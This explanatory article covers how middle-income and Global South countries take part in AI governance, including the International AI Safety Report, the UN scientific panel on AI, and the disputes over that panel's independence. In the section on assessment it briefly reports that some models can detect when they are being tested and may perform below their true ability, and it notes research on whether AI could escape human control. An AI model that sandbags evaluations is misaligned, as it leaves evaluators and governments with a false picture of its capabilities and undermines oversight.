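# Middle-income countries in international AI governance and scientific assessment

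## Which countries are meant, and how far they take part

International AI governance consists of the treaties, UN resolutions, summit declarations, technical standards and institutions through which states try to agree on how to develop and use artificial intelligence. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Nearly every other government has to decide how to use and regulate systems built abroad, usually without the staff or computers to test them.

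Middle-income countries and other developing states have asked for a scientific panel under the United Nations, forums in which every state has a seat, and terms on which richer countries would share computing power, training and money. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), which presented its first report that July.

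Diplomats and scholars call the states behind these proposals middle-income countries, the Global South, the G77 or middle powers, often treating the names as interchangeable. The groups overlap a good deal, but a statement by one does not commit the others.

### The country groups

Of these names only "middle-income country" rests on a measurement. The World Bank sorts economies by gross national income per person, which is what a country's residents earn in a year divided by their number, in dollars, with an adjustment that smooths out swings in exchange rates. The thresholds for the year to June 2027 appear in Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). A lower-middle-income country had between $1,176 and $4,635 per person in 2025, and an upper-middle-income country between $4,636 and $14,375. More than a hundred economies fall within these limits, among them India, Nigeria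 and Kenya in the lower class and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa in the upper. Most of the world's people live in them, according to Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?*

The ceiling of the middle-income band is about twelve times its floor, and a country can move between income classes without becoming noticeably richer. Six countries moved up in July 2026. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) attributes two of these moves largely to better statistics. Jordan found that its economy was nearly 10 per cent larger than previously estimated, and Togo cut its population estimate by 11.7 per cent after a census. The classification still matters because it helps determine which countries can borrow on cheap terms and receive development aid.

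"Global South" is a political label, with no official list, for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Some scholars prefer "Global Majority". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) applies that term to countries in the same regions that have "experienced socioeconomic marginalization" and whose communities others have treated as racial minorities. This definition is based on shared history and reflects income only indirectly. Malawi and Mozambique belong to the Global South but are too poor to count as middle-income, while Serbia and Albania are upper-middle-income but not usually counted in the Global South.

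The Group of 77 (G77) is a negotiating bloc that 77 developing countries founded in June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development. It kept the name as it grew to 134 members. The group describes its purpose as promoting its members' collective economic interests and strengthening their joint negotiating position at the UN. A chair speaks for all members, and the position rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Uruguay, the chair in 2026, is a high-income country by the World Bank's measure.

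A middle power is a state that has diplomatic or economic influence but is not a great power. The term does not depend on income, and it includes high-income countries such as Canada and South Korea as well as middle-income countries such as Brazil and India.

Six countries show how badly the groups line up. The table adds membership of the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich market economies.

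| Country | Income class | G77 | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Upper-middle | Yes, as "plus China" | No |
| United Arab Emirates | High | Yes | No |
| Chile | High | Yes | Yes |
| Costa Rica | High | Yes | Yes |
| Mexico | Upper-middle | Unclear since 2023 | Yes |
| Türkiye | Upper-middle | No | Yes |

The income classes come from the World Bank's country list for the year to June 2026. They are still current, since none of the six changed class in July 2026. Costa Rica moved into the high-income class in July 2025, according to the World Bank's *Understanding country income*, so slightly older literature counts it as a middle-income country.

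The Group of 77 describes its membership as 133 states "plus China" and issues joint statements as "the Group of 77 and China". China is a middle-income country but not a middle power, and it is the only middle-income country with frontier developers that rival the American companies. It can therefore speak as both a developing country and a supplier in debates about access to AI.

Mexico helped found the G77 but left in 1994 when it joined the OECD. At the group's Havana summit in September 2023, the Mexican foreign minister repeated her government's wish to return, according to the Cuban news agency Prensa Latina. Other press reports said the members approved the request unanimously. But the group still gives its membership as 134, the same as before the summit, so it is unclear whether Mexico has rejoined.

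A text from "the G77 and China" is issued on behalf of a group that includes the United Arab Emirates and Chile, whose average incomes are above the middle-income ceiling, but not Türkiye, whose average income is below it. Middle-income countries have no chair and issue no joint statements as a group.

### Two counts of participation

The best-known figures on who takes part come from a September 2024 count by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts chosen by the Secretary-General. The body picked seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 member states had joined each. Seven countries had joined all seven, 68 had joined some, and 118 had joined none. Most of the 118 were in the Global South, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*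 (2025).

The count of seven countries that took part in every sampled initiative is weaker evidence than the count of 118 that took part in none. One of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, the club of seven large rich democracies, so only the G7's members could have taken part in them all. Several of the others were open to more countries, and joining any one of them was enough to keep a country out of the 118. That figure still depends on the choice of sample. The advisory body left out UN texts, such as UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and regional ones, such as the strategy that the African Union released in July 2024. A country could have worked on both and still be counted among the 118. The count is also two years old and predates every event in the timeline below.

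The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) found that only six of the 40 countries surveyed had signed all five key international declarations on AI safety. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and his colleagues in Beijing published the index in February 2025. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, repeated the figure in a November 2025 report, but Zeng co-led that report too, so it does not confirm the figure independently.

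"Signed" and "declarations" are both a little loose. The five items in the index that concern governments are these:

- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit, in 2023
- the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit of 2024
- a call to action on military uses of AI, from 2023
- a blueprint for action on military uses of AI, from 2024
- attendance at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in November 2024

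Four of the five are texts, two of them about armed forces, and the fifth is a meeting. Only six countries took part in all five, and all are high-income: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Canada took part in all but the 2024 military text, and Germany in all but the meeting.

The full table in the index covers 40 countries, of which 12 are middle-income and none is low-income. The middle-income countries averaged 0.8 of the five items, against 2.2 for the 28 high-income countries. China, India, Indonesia and Türkiye had two each, Brazil and Mexico had one each, and Argentina, Colombia, Malaysia, Peru, South Africa and Thailand had none. Income does not explain all of the gap, since nine high-income countries also had none, seven of them members of the European Union.

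The main weakness is the sample. South Africa is the only African country in it, so it leaves out Kenya, a lower-middle-income country and a founding member of the network of safety institutes. The two counts, 118 of 193 and 34 of 40, cover different countries and different initiatives, so they cannot be compared to show a trend.

Neither count distinguishes between governments that were not invited, those that had no official to send, and those that read the text and declined to sign. In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom, which have the maximum score in both counts, refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, and nobody took this as a sign that they had been excluded. A signature is also a poor measure of influence, since a state may endorse a declaration that others drafted.

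There has been some widening since 2024. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum linked to the OECD, resolved under India's chairmanship to seek members among low- and middle-income countries, and Morocco decided to join after a ministerial meeting in Belgrade, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records. (The ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency.)

### What these countries lack and what they have

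Computing power is the clearest shortage. According to the World Internet Conference, countries of the Global North hold 75 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Africa holds less than 1 per cent. Relative to income per person, the specialised chips used to train and run AI often cost African buyers 10 to 30 times what they cost buyers in developed countries. Okolo and Raji note that the United States alone has almost half of the world's data centres, and they cite a projection that training a leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027. Few universities or ministries anywhere could pay that, so there is a gap between a handful of companies and everyone else as well as between North and South.

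Ownership of AI technology follows a similar pattern, with China among the main owners. China holds 69.7 per cent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 per cent, which leaves about 16 per cent for all other countries. Patent counts are a rough guide because they do not measure quality, but adjusting for quality would hardly raise the ranking of Nigeria or Peru.

Testing staff are even scarcer. Of the 40 countries in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, nine had set up or designated an institution for AI safety by February 2025, and only two of those, China and Argentina, were middle-income. Argentina qualified because of a security unit that its government had announced among new tools against cybercrime, which is different work from examining a frontier model. Nine countries in the index had both a national law touching on AI safety and a technical or policy framework for it, and China was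 the only middle-income country among them.

Many governments have written AI strategies. Okolo and Raji counted thirteen African countries that had a national strategy or a draft of one by July 2025. But the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, which compared 135 countries, found that many countries with strategies and laws lacked the institutions and enforcement tools to carry them out.

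However, middle-income countries have most of the world's people and therefore most of the potential AI users, though poor internet connections hold many of them back. In Africa, 37 per cent of people are online, compared with a world average of 67 per cent. AI companies can still grow in these markets.

The countries also have AI talent but lose some of it to other countries. Indian authors wrote 784 of the AI safety papers in the index's database, more than French or Japanese authors did. Okolo and Raji cite research that identifies Bangalore, São Paulo, Lagos, Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur as among the emerging centres of AI work. They also cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, the largest share of them to the United States.

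These countries also each have a vote in the UN General Assembly, where the G77 makes up about two-thirds of the membership. The UN panel went through the Assembly, unlike any of the initiatives in either count.

### Timeline, from September 2024

- September 2024: UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, in which they commit themselves to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
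- November 2024: The International Network of AI Safety Institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- February 2025: The AI Action Summit in Paris issues a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, without the United States and the United Kingdom.
- April 2025: African governments sign the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali.
- Early July 2025: The leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issue a statement on the global governance of AI.
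- Late July 2025: China proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.
- August 2025: The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, which creates the UN panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- September 2025: The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian bloc that includes China, India and Russia, calls at its Tianjin summit for closer cooperation on AI infrastructure, talent and investment.
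- February 2026: The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series that began at Bletchley to meet in a middle-income country.
- July 2026: The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva, where the panel presents its first report and the United States takes part only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

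## What scientific assessment of AI is, and who needs it

A scientific assessment is a review in which experts tell governments what existing research shows, how strong the evidence is and where researchers disagree. The experts do not run their own experiments. The UN General Assembly created the UN panel in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) and asked it for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. People often confuse this work with model evaluation, standard-setting and inspection, each of which requires a different kind of access to AI systems.

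### Assessment, evaluation, standards and inspection

Model evaluation is direct testing of a system. During 2025, several companies tested new models before release to see whether they could help a novice develop biological weapons. The companies could not rule this out, so they added safeguards, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report. Such testing requires access to the unreleased model, but anyone with an account can test a public chatbot with questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI. One method for detecting dishonest answers uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Outsiders can apply this method to a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

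Standard-setters set out what developers and users of AI should do. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, lists what an organisation must have in place to manage its AI systems, such as a policy and a procedure for assessing risk. Standard-setters need to understand the technology but do not need access to any particular model.

An inspector checks whether a particular company obeys a rule, and needs access that the company cannot refuse. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to check whether the provider complies. Inspectors may run the same tests as evaluators, but they have the legal power to penalize a company for a bad result.

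The UN panel only carries out assessments. The United Nations says it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". Its mandate gives it no right to test a model or see a company's files, so its report can tell governments only what others have found. If the tests were poor or a company withheld the results, the panel can point out the gap but cannot fill it.

### The argument from unequal information

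The case for a shared assessment rests on the difference between what AI companies know and what governments know. It has four premises:

1. Governments need evidence on AI's capabilities and risks to make policy.
2. Most of that evidence comes from the companies that build the systems.
3. Most states cannot check it.
4. A common body can weigh the evidence more cheaply and more credibly than each state could alone.

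If all four hold, a state without a frontier developer is better off with a shared assessment than with company statements or its own review. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave a short version of this argument at the UN panel's first meeting in March 2026, saying that no country, company or field of research could see the full picture alone (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

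Governments often have to act before the evidence is available. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to harm.

Governments also need evidence about local conditions, as well as about AI itself. A ministry deciding whether to let AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) run software in the power grid needs to know what frontier models can do. A health ministry needs to know at least as much about its own clinics. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat them. Effects on jobs also vary between countries. American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment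 of roughly 15 per cent, while Danish data show almost no effect. The UN panel notes in its report that research on AI's impacts comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. The studies needed for many decisions in Kenya or Peru do not exist yet, and a body that reviews existing research cannot supply them.

**Most evidence comes from developers.** Beyond what some laws require companies to disclose, government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The companies also largely design the safety tests that others use to judge them. The UN panel also reports that private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, but this is only indirect support for the claim about evidence because it concerns who builds the models.

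Much of the evidence about AI comes from outside the companies that develop it. Independent researchers run benchmarks and track the scores. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents. Developers have better evidence about closed models, what happens before release, and how people use their products. Their advantage is much smaller on AI's effects on schools or wages.

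Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the UN panel. The count of safety institutions in the *Global Index for AI Safety* suggests the same. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a country's income and applies to many rich countries as well.

Middle-income countries can run some tests of AI models themselves. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and their safeguards may not fit local habits. The UN panel gives the example of a scam in an East African language that works through mobile money. A university in Nairobi could test for that with an ordinary account, and would probably do it better than a laboratory in California. It would have far more trouble measuring whether a model can break into computer networks. Even well-equipped testers find this difficult,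 because some models can detect when they are being tested and may perform below their true ability.

**A common body is cheaper and more credible than separate national reviews.** More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main assessment before the UN panel's. If each of the 193 UN member states commissioned a review on that scale, they would need over 19,000 expert positions in total, mostly to read the same papers. Every government can use a shared report for free, but each still needs officials who can apply it to local conditions.

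Credibility is harder to establish. A government has reason to doubt a review by a rival state or by a company that wants to sell to it, and is more likely to accept one from a body it helped appoint. But a review that governments accept can still be wrong. If a shared body misreads a study, every government receives the same mistake, which separate reviews might have caught.

The premises are also in tension. If developers hold the evidence and outsiders cannot check it, a panel that only reads what developers publish is in much the same position as a ministry. The panel can still compare companies' claims with each other and with independent research, and identify what nobody has measured, which few ministries have the staff to do. But to verify a claim about a closed model, it would need testers with access to that model.

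Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a milder remedy, an advisory council that would meet regularly. They noted that people in the industry have "unparalleled information" on capabilities and risks, and thought these people might share more of it through the council. The General Assembly did not create such a council, but its resolution lets the UN panel set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

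The argument therefore gives states without frontier developers good reason to want a shared assessment, as an affordable second opinion on what companies and researchers publish. It does not show that an assessment can replace testing. It also does not show that the assessment has to come from the UN, since governments already had one from another source.

### The International AI Safety Report

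The *International AI Safety Report* began at the Bletchley summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version followed in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice on its procedures. The second edition came out in February 2026.

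Bengio leads a team of just over 30 writers, who have full discretion over the content. Almost all of those who list an employer work at universities and institutes in North America and Europe. One exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. Outside specialists review early drafts, and companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and civil society groups comment on a later one. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, run the secretariat.

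Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition 29 countries nominated a member each, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. By the current classes of the World Bank, ten of the 29 are middle-income countries:

- lower-middle-income: India, Kenya and Nigeria
- upper-middle-income: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, Türkiye and Ukraine

Rwanda is the only low-income country with a seat. The seats go to states that Britain invited to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, so South Africa, Egypt, Pakistan and Viet Nam have none.

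The nominees have quite different backgrounds. According to the UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*, by July 2025 Brazil, China and India had each nominated a professor, while Kenya, Nigeria and Türkiye had nominated people who worked for a ministry. The list also included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the report's 2026 edition does not include the United States among the nominating countries.

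The advisers give technical feedback, and the writers use it where they think it appropriate. Under the project's procedures, the report should explain where experts disagree and may record dissenting views. A middle-income government with a nominee can therefore get an objection heard, but no government, including Britain's, can block a finding. A government without a nominee can read the report but has no formal way to comment on the draft.

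The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the first. Bengio and colleagues confined it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. They therefore dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The remaining topics are malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons; malfunctions, including loss of human control; and wider effects on labour markets and personal autonomy.

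Two of its findings matter to countries that buy AI from abroad. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but the share is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such measures remain voluntary.

The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in a foreword that, for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. He also called fair access to computing power and data essential. A report on frontier risks can address these concerns only partly. The UN panel's mandate covers them more fully.

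| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Authors | A writing team under one chair | 40 members with three-year terms |
| Governments' part | 29 nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints the members |
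| Main audience | Governments at the AI summits | All UN member states, at the Global Dialogue |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The UN panel can examine crop forecasting or teaching software as readily as cyberattacks, and every member state had a say in appointing it. But its 40 members have to cover a far wider field than the Safety Report does, so they are likely to cover each part in less depth.

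The two bodies also share people. Bengio is one of the UN panel's two co-chairs. Its members include Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the advisory panel, as well as Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, who were both senior advisers to the Safety Report. The overlap saves effort and spreads experience, but agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it would be if the groups were unconnected.

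### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

Both reports face the objection that AI changes faster than experts can write about it. The UN panel on AI has to report every year, while older scientific bodies take much longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six to seven years to complete an assessment cycle, and the equivalent platform for biodiversity takes about three. Tony Oweke, who represented the G77 in the UN's AI negotiations, gives these figures in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The longer cycles leave time for extensive review of drafts and, in the climate panel's case, for governments to approve the summaries.

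Whether a year is short enough depends on how fast AI advances. One common measure is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete. The UN panel cites research in which this time doubled every four to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) and Anthropic (June 2026) both put the doubling time at roughly four months.

The growth between two reports is 2 raised to the number of doublings between them. With a four-month doubling time, task length doubles three times in a year, so it grows eightfold (2 × 2 × 2). The table applies the same calculation to each body's timetable.

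| Time between reports | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (UN panel on AI) | 8-fold | about 3-fold |
| 3 years (biodiversity platform) | 512-fold | about 35-fold |
| 6 years (climate panel, at its fastest) | about 262,000-fold | about 1,250-fold |

The bottom row shows why the climate panel's timetable would not suit AI. It is not a forecast, because a trend of this kind may not last six years.

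The 2026 Safety Report (Bengio et al.), whose evidence dates from before December 2025, stated that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. If that task length doubled every four months, it would reach about four hours by December 2026. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach around an hour and 40 minutes. An official who quoted "half an hour" at the end of 2026 would be wrong in either case. The report also gives an increase from under ten minutes to about thirty in a year, which is slower than doubling every four months, so the four-hour estimate is better treated as the fast end of the range. The trend comes from software tasks, so a government can learn little from it about how quickly AI is improving at nursing or farm advice.

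Other findings last longer. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, and that ranking is unlikely to change within a year. The shortage of AI tools for most of the world's 7,000 languages will not disappear between reports either. Even an old capability figure can be useful if it comes with its date and the rate of growth, because readers then know it is probably too low and can roughly correct it.

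Findings that something is not yet possible are more dangerous than other findings when they become outdated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. Readers cannot work out from a growth rate when such a statement will stop being true, so someone has to check it again.

The usual reply is that the UN panel can publish between annual reports. It may issue thematic briefs whenever it sees fit, and it has promised to revise its preliminary report during the year. A brief every six months would cut the growth between publications from eightfold to just under threefold, and one every four months would cut it to twofold. The panel has shown it can work at that speed, since it released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after it first met on 3 March.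 Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

Morse and colleagues had proposed a firmer schedule. Each of four working groups would publish a report and an update six months later, with extra papers on urgent topics. The main committee would build the annual report from these. The General Assembly let the panel decide how many briefs to publish and when. Its resolution also provides for updates up to twice a year, at which the co-chairs report on the panel's work and hear governments' views, but it does not require them to present new findings.

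Oweke points out that briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and an error in a brief could spread quickly among governments that have no staff to check it. The members serve in a personal capacity, and many have other jobs, so frequent briefs would leave them less time for the main report. A panel that reviews existing research also has to wait for researchers to produce it. If a company releases a model in May and the first independent study appears in October, a brief in June can report little beyond the company's own tests.

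Even if assessments were published faster, governments would still take time to act on them. If a law took two years to draft and pass, the length of task that AI can complete would meanwhile double six times at the four-month rate, a 64-fold increase. Legislators can allow for this by letting a regulator revise technical thresholds as new assessments appear, provided the regulator has staff who can understand them.

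## Who should control the UN panel

The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 called the future panel "independent", and UN member states spent most of the following year arguing about what the word meant. A scientific panel is independent if those with a stake in its findings cannot decide what it reports. For AI, those with a stake include companies, governments and the UN's own agencies. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the G77, recalls in his Council on Foreign Relations essay that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies but could not agree on how much influence they themselves should have.

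As co-facilitators of the talks, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain consulted the other states and wrote the drafts. Costa Rica belongs to the G77, but a co-facilitator acts for the whole General Assembly. Iraq read out the G77's statements, while Kenya negotiated for the bloc. Oweke, who worked at Kenya's UN mission, was the lead negotiator, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance*. His essay is therefore well informed about the dispute, but it comes from one of the parties.

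### The G77's design

The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) of 19 February asked for a structure like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with four parts:

- a plenary of government representatives
- a bureau, or leadership group, that member states would elect with a fair balance of regions
- an executive or steering committee
- working groups of independent experts

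Only the experts in the working groups would be independent of governments. States would sit in the plenary themselves and choose the leaders.

The bloc also wanted the panel to commission studies where research was missing, particularly on developing countries. The panel could then have paid for a study of AI and jobs in Kenya, for example, instead of just reporting that none existed. The panel would have needed a research budget, which the statement did not mention. The G77 also asked for annual reports on AI's capabilities, risks and policy gaps, quarterly digests of new research, and special reports on emerging trends.

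On 28 February the co-facilitators circulated the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of what governments had said so far. It described a panel of independent experts, with no plenary. Anyone could nominate candidates, and a selection committee would oversee the choice.

The G77 replied on 14 March that it "strongly rejects" the committee. In its view, a committee would have nothing to do, because states would elect the bureau and the scientists would have to meet set criteria. The elements paper did not say who would appoint the committee, which gave states that wanted a say in the membership another reason to be wary. In the same speech, the G77 asked for fellowships or training for people from developing countries, citing the climate panel's scholarships as a precedent. It also wanted member states to see where the AI panel's money came from.

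Neither speech said whether the plenary would approve the text of the panel's reports. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries, so copying that model in full would have given governments the same power over findings on AI.

Oweke later said the bloc had asked for a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, and for a bigger role in nominating experts. This is a much milder request than a plenary of governments. Either the G77 lowered its demands during the talks or Oweke understated its original ones.

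### How the climate and biodiversity panels work

The climate panel and its counterpart for nature, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), both divide the work between governments and scientists. Oweke describes the division in roughly these steps:

1. Governments help to define the questions that a report will answer.
2. Experts assess the research and draft the report.
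3. Governments review the drafts.
4. Governments approve a summary for policymakers.

In both bodies, a plenary of all member states also sets the rules, including those on conflicts of interest and on preparing and approving reports.

Approving the summary gives governments the most direct influence over the wording. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments on the climate panel go through the summary line by line. They approve it by consensus, so one government's objection can hold up a sentence until the others change it. The experts remain responsible for the evidence and conclusions in the full report, but a busy minister is more likely to read the summary.

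Governments find it harder to disown a summary they have approved, and their negotiators can treat its findings as common ground. But approval takes time, and Oweke concedes that it has become harder in the climate panel as climate change has become more politicised. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden think the summary threatens the climate panel's independence more than the panel's funding does.

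The G77 requested this model with a much faster timetable than the climate panel's. In its speeches of February and March, the bloc did not explain how a plenary of 193 governments would meet that timetable.

### The arguments for and against a government channel

The G77's case is about whether anyone would use the panel's work. Its statements and Oweke's essay contain an argument with four premises:

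1. An assessment is useful only if governments act on it.
2. Governments act on findings from a body that responds to their priorities and represents their circumstances.
3. A plenary and an elected bureau would give every government that connection.
4. Clear rules can keep the governments' role separate from the experts' judgement of the evidence.

Governments are the panel's main audience, though journalists, courts and researchers can also use its assessments. A ministry with few experts of its own is unlikely to act on a report by people it does not know. The climate panel only partly supports the claim that governments act on what they help to produce. Governments have approved its summaries for decades, but many have still cut emissions slowly.

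A seat in a plenary also gives some states more influence than others. A large country can send a team of specialists to every meeting, while a small mission may have one diplomat covering AI along with several other subjects. The small mission would still gain some influence from its seat, especially if it voted with the rest of the G77.

The opposing case is about whether anyone would believe the panel. Oweke writes that the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the European Union stressed that it had consistently given priority to the panel's scientific independence, according to the UN's account of the meeting. This argument also has four premises:

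1. An assessment is useful only if readers believe that it follows the evidence.
2. Governments have interests in the findings, as buyers and regulators of AI or as hosts of the companies that build it.
3. A formal channel lets them pursue those interests through the choice of questions, authors and wording.
4. Readers cannot tell which sentences governments bargained over, so they start to doubt the rest.

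The claim about governments' interests is hard to dispute, but the argument is weaker in assuming that removing the formal channel removes their influence. Governments also nominate candidates, employ many scientists and fund international bodies. Pressure through an employer or a donor is harder to see than an objection in a plenary, where at least the other delegations know who made it.

ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) called for safeguards against both corporate capture and state dominance. It recommended that panel members keep disclosing their financial, professional and personal interests after appointment, because a scientist with no government ties may still depend on a company for research money.

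In April 2025, Morse, Trager and Lall proposed a compromise in which the UN General Assembly would elect 40 member states to an advisory council for three years. The Secretary-General would draw up a list of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to government or industry, and the council would approve the list. These experts would write the annual report.

Any council member could then add a footnote to the report recording its disagreement. The proposal compares these footnotes to the reservations that states attach when they join a treaty but reject part of it. Changing the report itself would take a two-thirds majority of the council. The council would also approve the final report, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not.

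### A finding that embarrasses a large state

Suppose the experts find that chatbots from one large member state fail safety tests far more often than their competitors, and that the state's regulator knew this. The government wants the finding removed.

If a plenary must approve the summary by consensus, a government that dislikes a finding in it can object until the others soften or drop the sentence. The finding would remain in the full report, but if the panel has to publish in time for an annual meeting, the threat of delay may be enough to remove it from the summary. The United States, China and Malawi would all have this veto, though a small state would find it harder to hold out alone.

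Under the compromise, the same government could add a footnote if it had a seat on the council, but it would need 27 of the 40 votes to change the sentence. The finding would probably survive, and readers would see who disputed it. However, 14 states could block approval of the whole report, because the remaining 26 would fall just short of two-thirds.

The two-thirds rule also protects the text less well against a large bloc. If the G77 had the same share of the council as of the General Assembly, it would have 28 votes, enough to rewrite a sentence if its members voted together. Morse and colleagues suggested three or four seats for each region, with open elections for the rest, which would make this outcome less certain but would not prevent it.

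If governments had no channel to the panel, it would publish the sentence unchanged. The government could then call the report biased without contradicting itself, because it would never have approved the text. It could also refuse to fund the panel or press for friendlier members next time.

The arguments weigh against the G77's model if the plenary approves summaries by consensus. Governments would then negotiate the wording of findings, so their role could not stay separate from that of the experts. Any government could also veto a finding, and the one with the most to hide would have the most reason to do so. That government's approval would be worth little to other states. Kenya, for example, could use a finding to choose a safer chatbot whether or not the government concerned accepted it.

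Approval would matter more if the remedy depended on that government, for example if only it could make the company fix its product. Even then, the report could keep the finding and note the disagreement in a footnote. The compromise therefore handles this case better than a consensus plenary would, but its rule for approving the whole report needs a fallback for when the council cannot agree.

### From the zero draft to resolution 79/325

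The first full text, or zero draft, appeared on 19 March 2025, five days after the G77 rejected a selection committee. It omitted the committee and split the panel in two. CADE, a civil society project that follows digital policy, describes an Expert Committee of 20 and an Advisory Committee of 40 in its *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The Secretary-General would appoint the experts, who would oversee everything the panel published, and the General Assembly would elect the advisers, who would contribute to the work.

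The draft split the 40 advisory seats equally among the UN's five regional groups (International Chamber of Commerce [ICC], 2025), so each group would have had eight. The advisers would have served in a personal capacity, so they would not have formed the plenary of governments that the G77 wanted.

The first revision, of 15 May, came closest to the G77's design. It proposed a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give input. But it also brought back a selection body, contrary to the G77's position. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, an Independent Appointment Committee would choose all 40 panel members. The plenary would elect ten of the committee's members from candidates nominated by states, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten.

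The second revision of the UN General Assembly draft, dated 4 June, removed both bodies. Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend a closed list of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint, giving "due consideration" to nominations from member states and others. The revision also required the annual report to be "non-prescriptive".

In mid-June Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that the G77 and China had said they could not support this draft. The organisation, which works on human rights online, had preferred the appointment committee and objected that the new way of appointing members gave states too much power.

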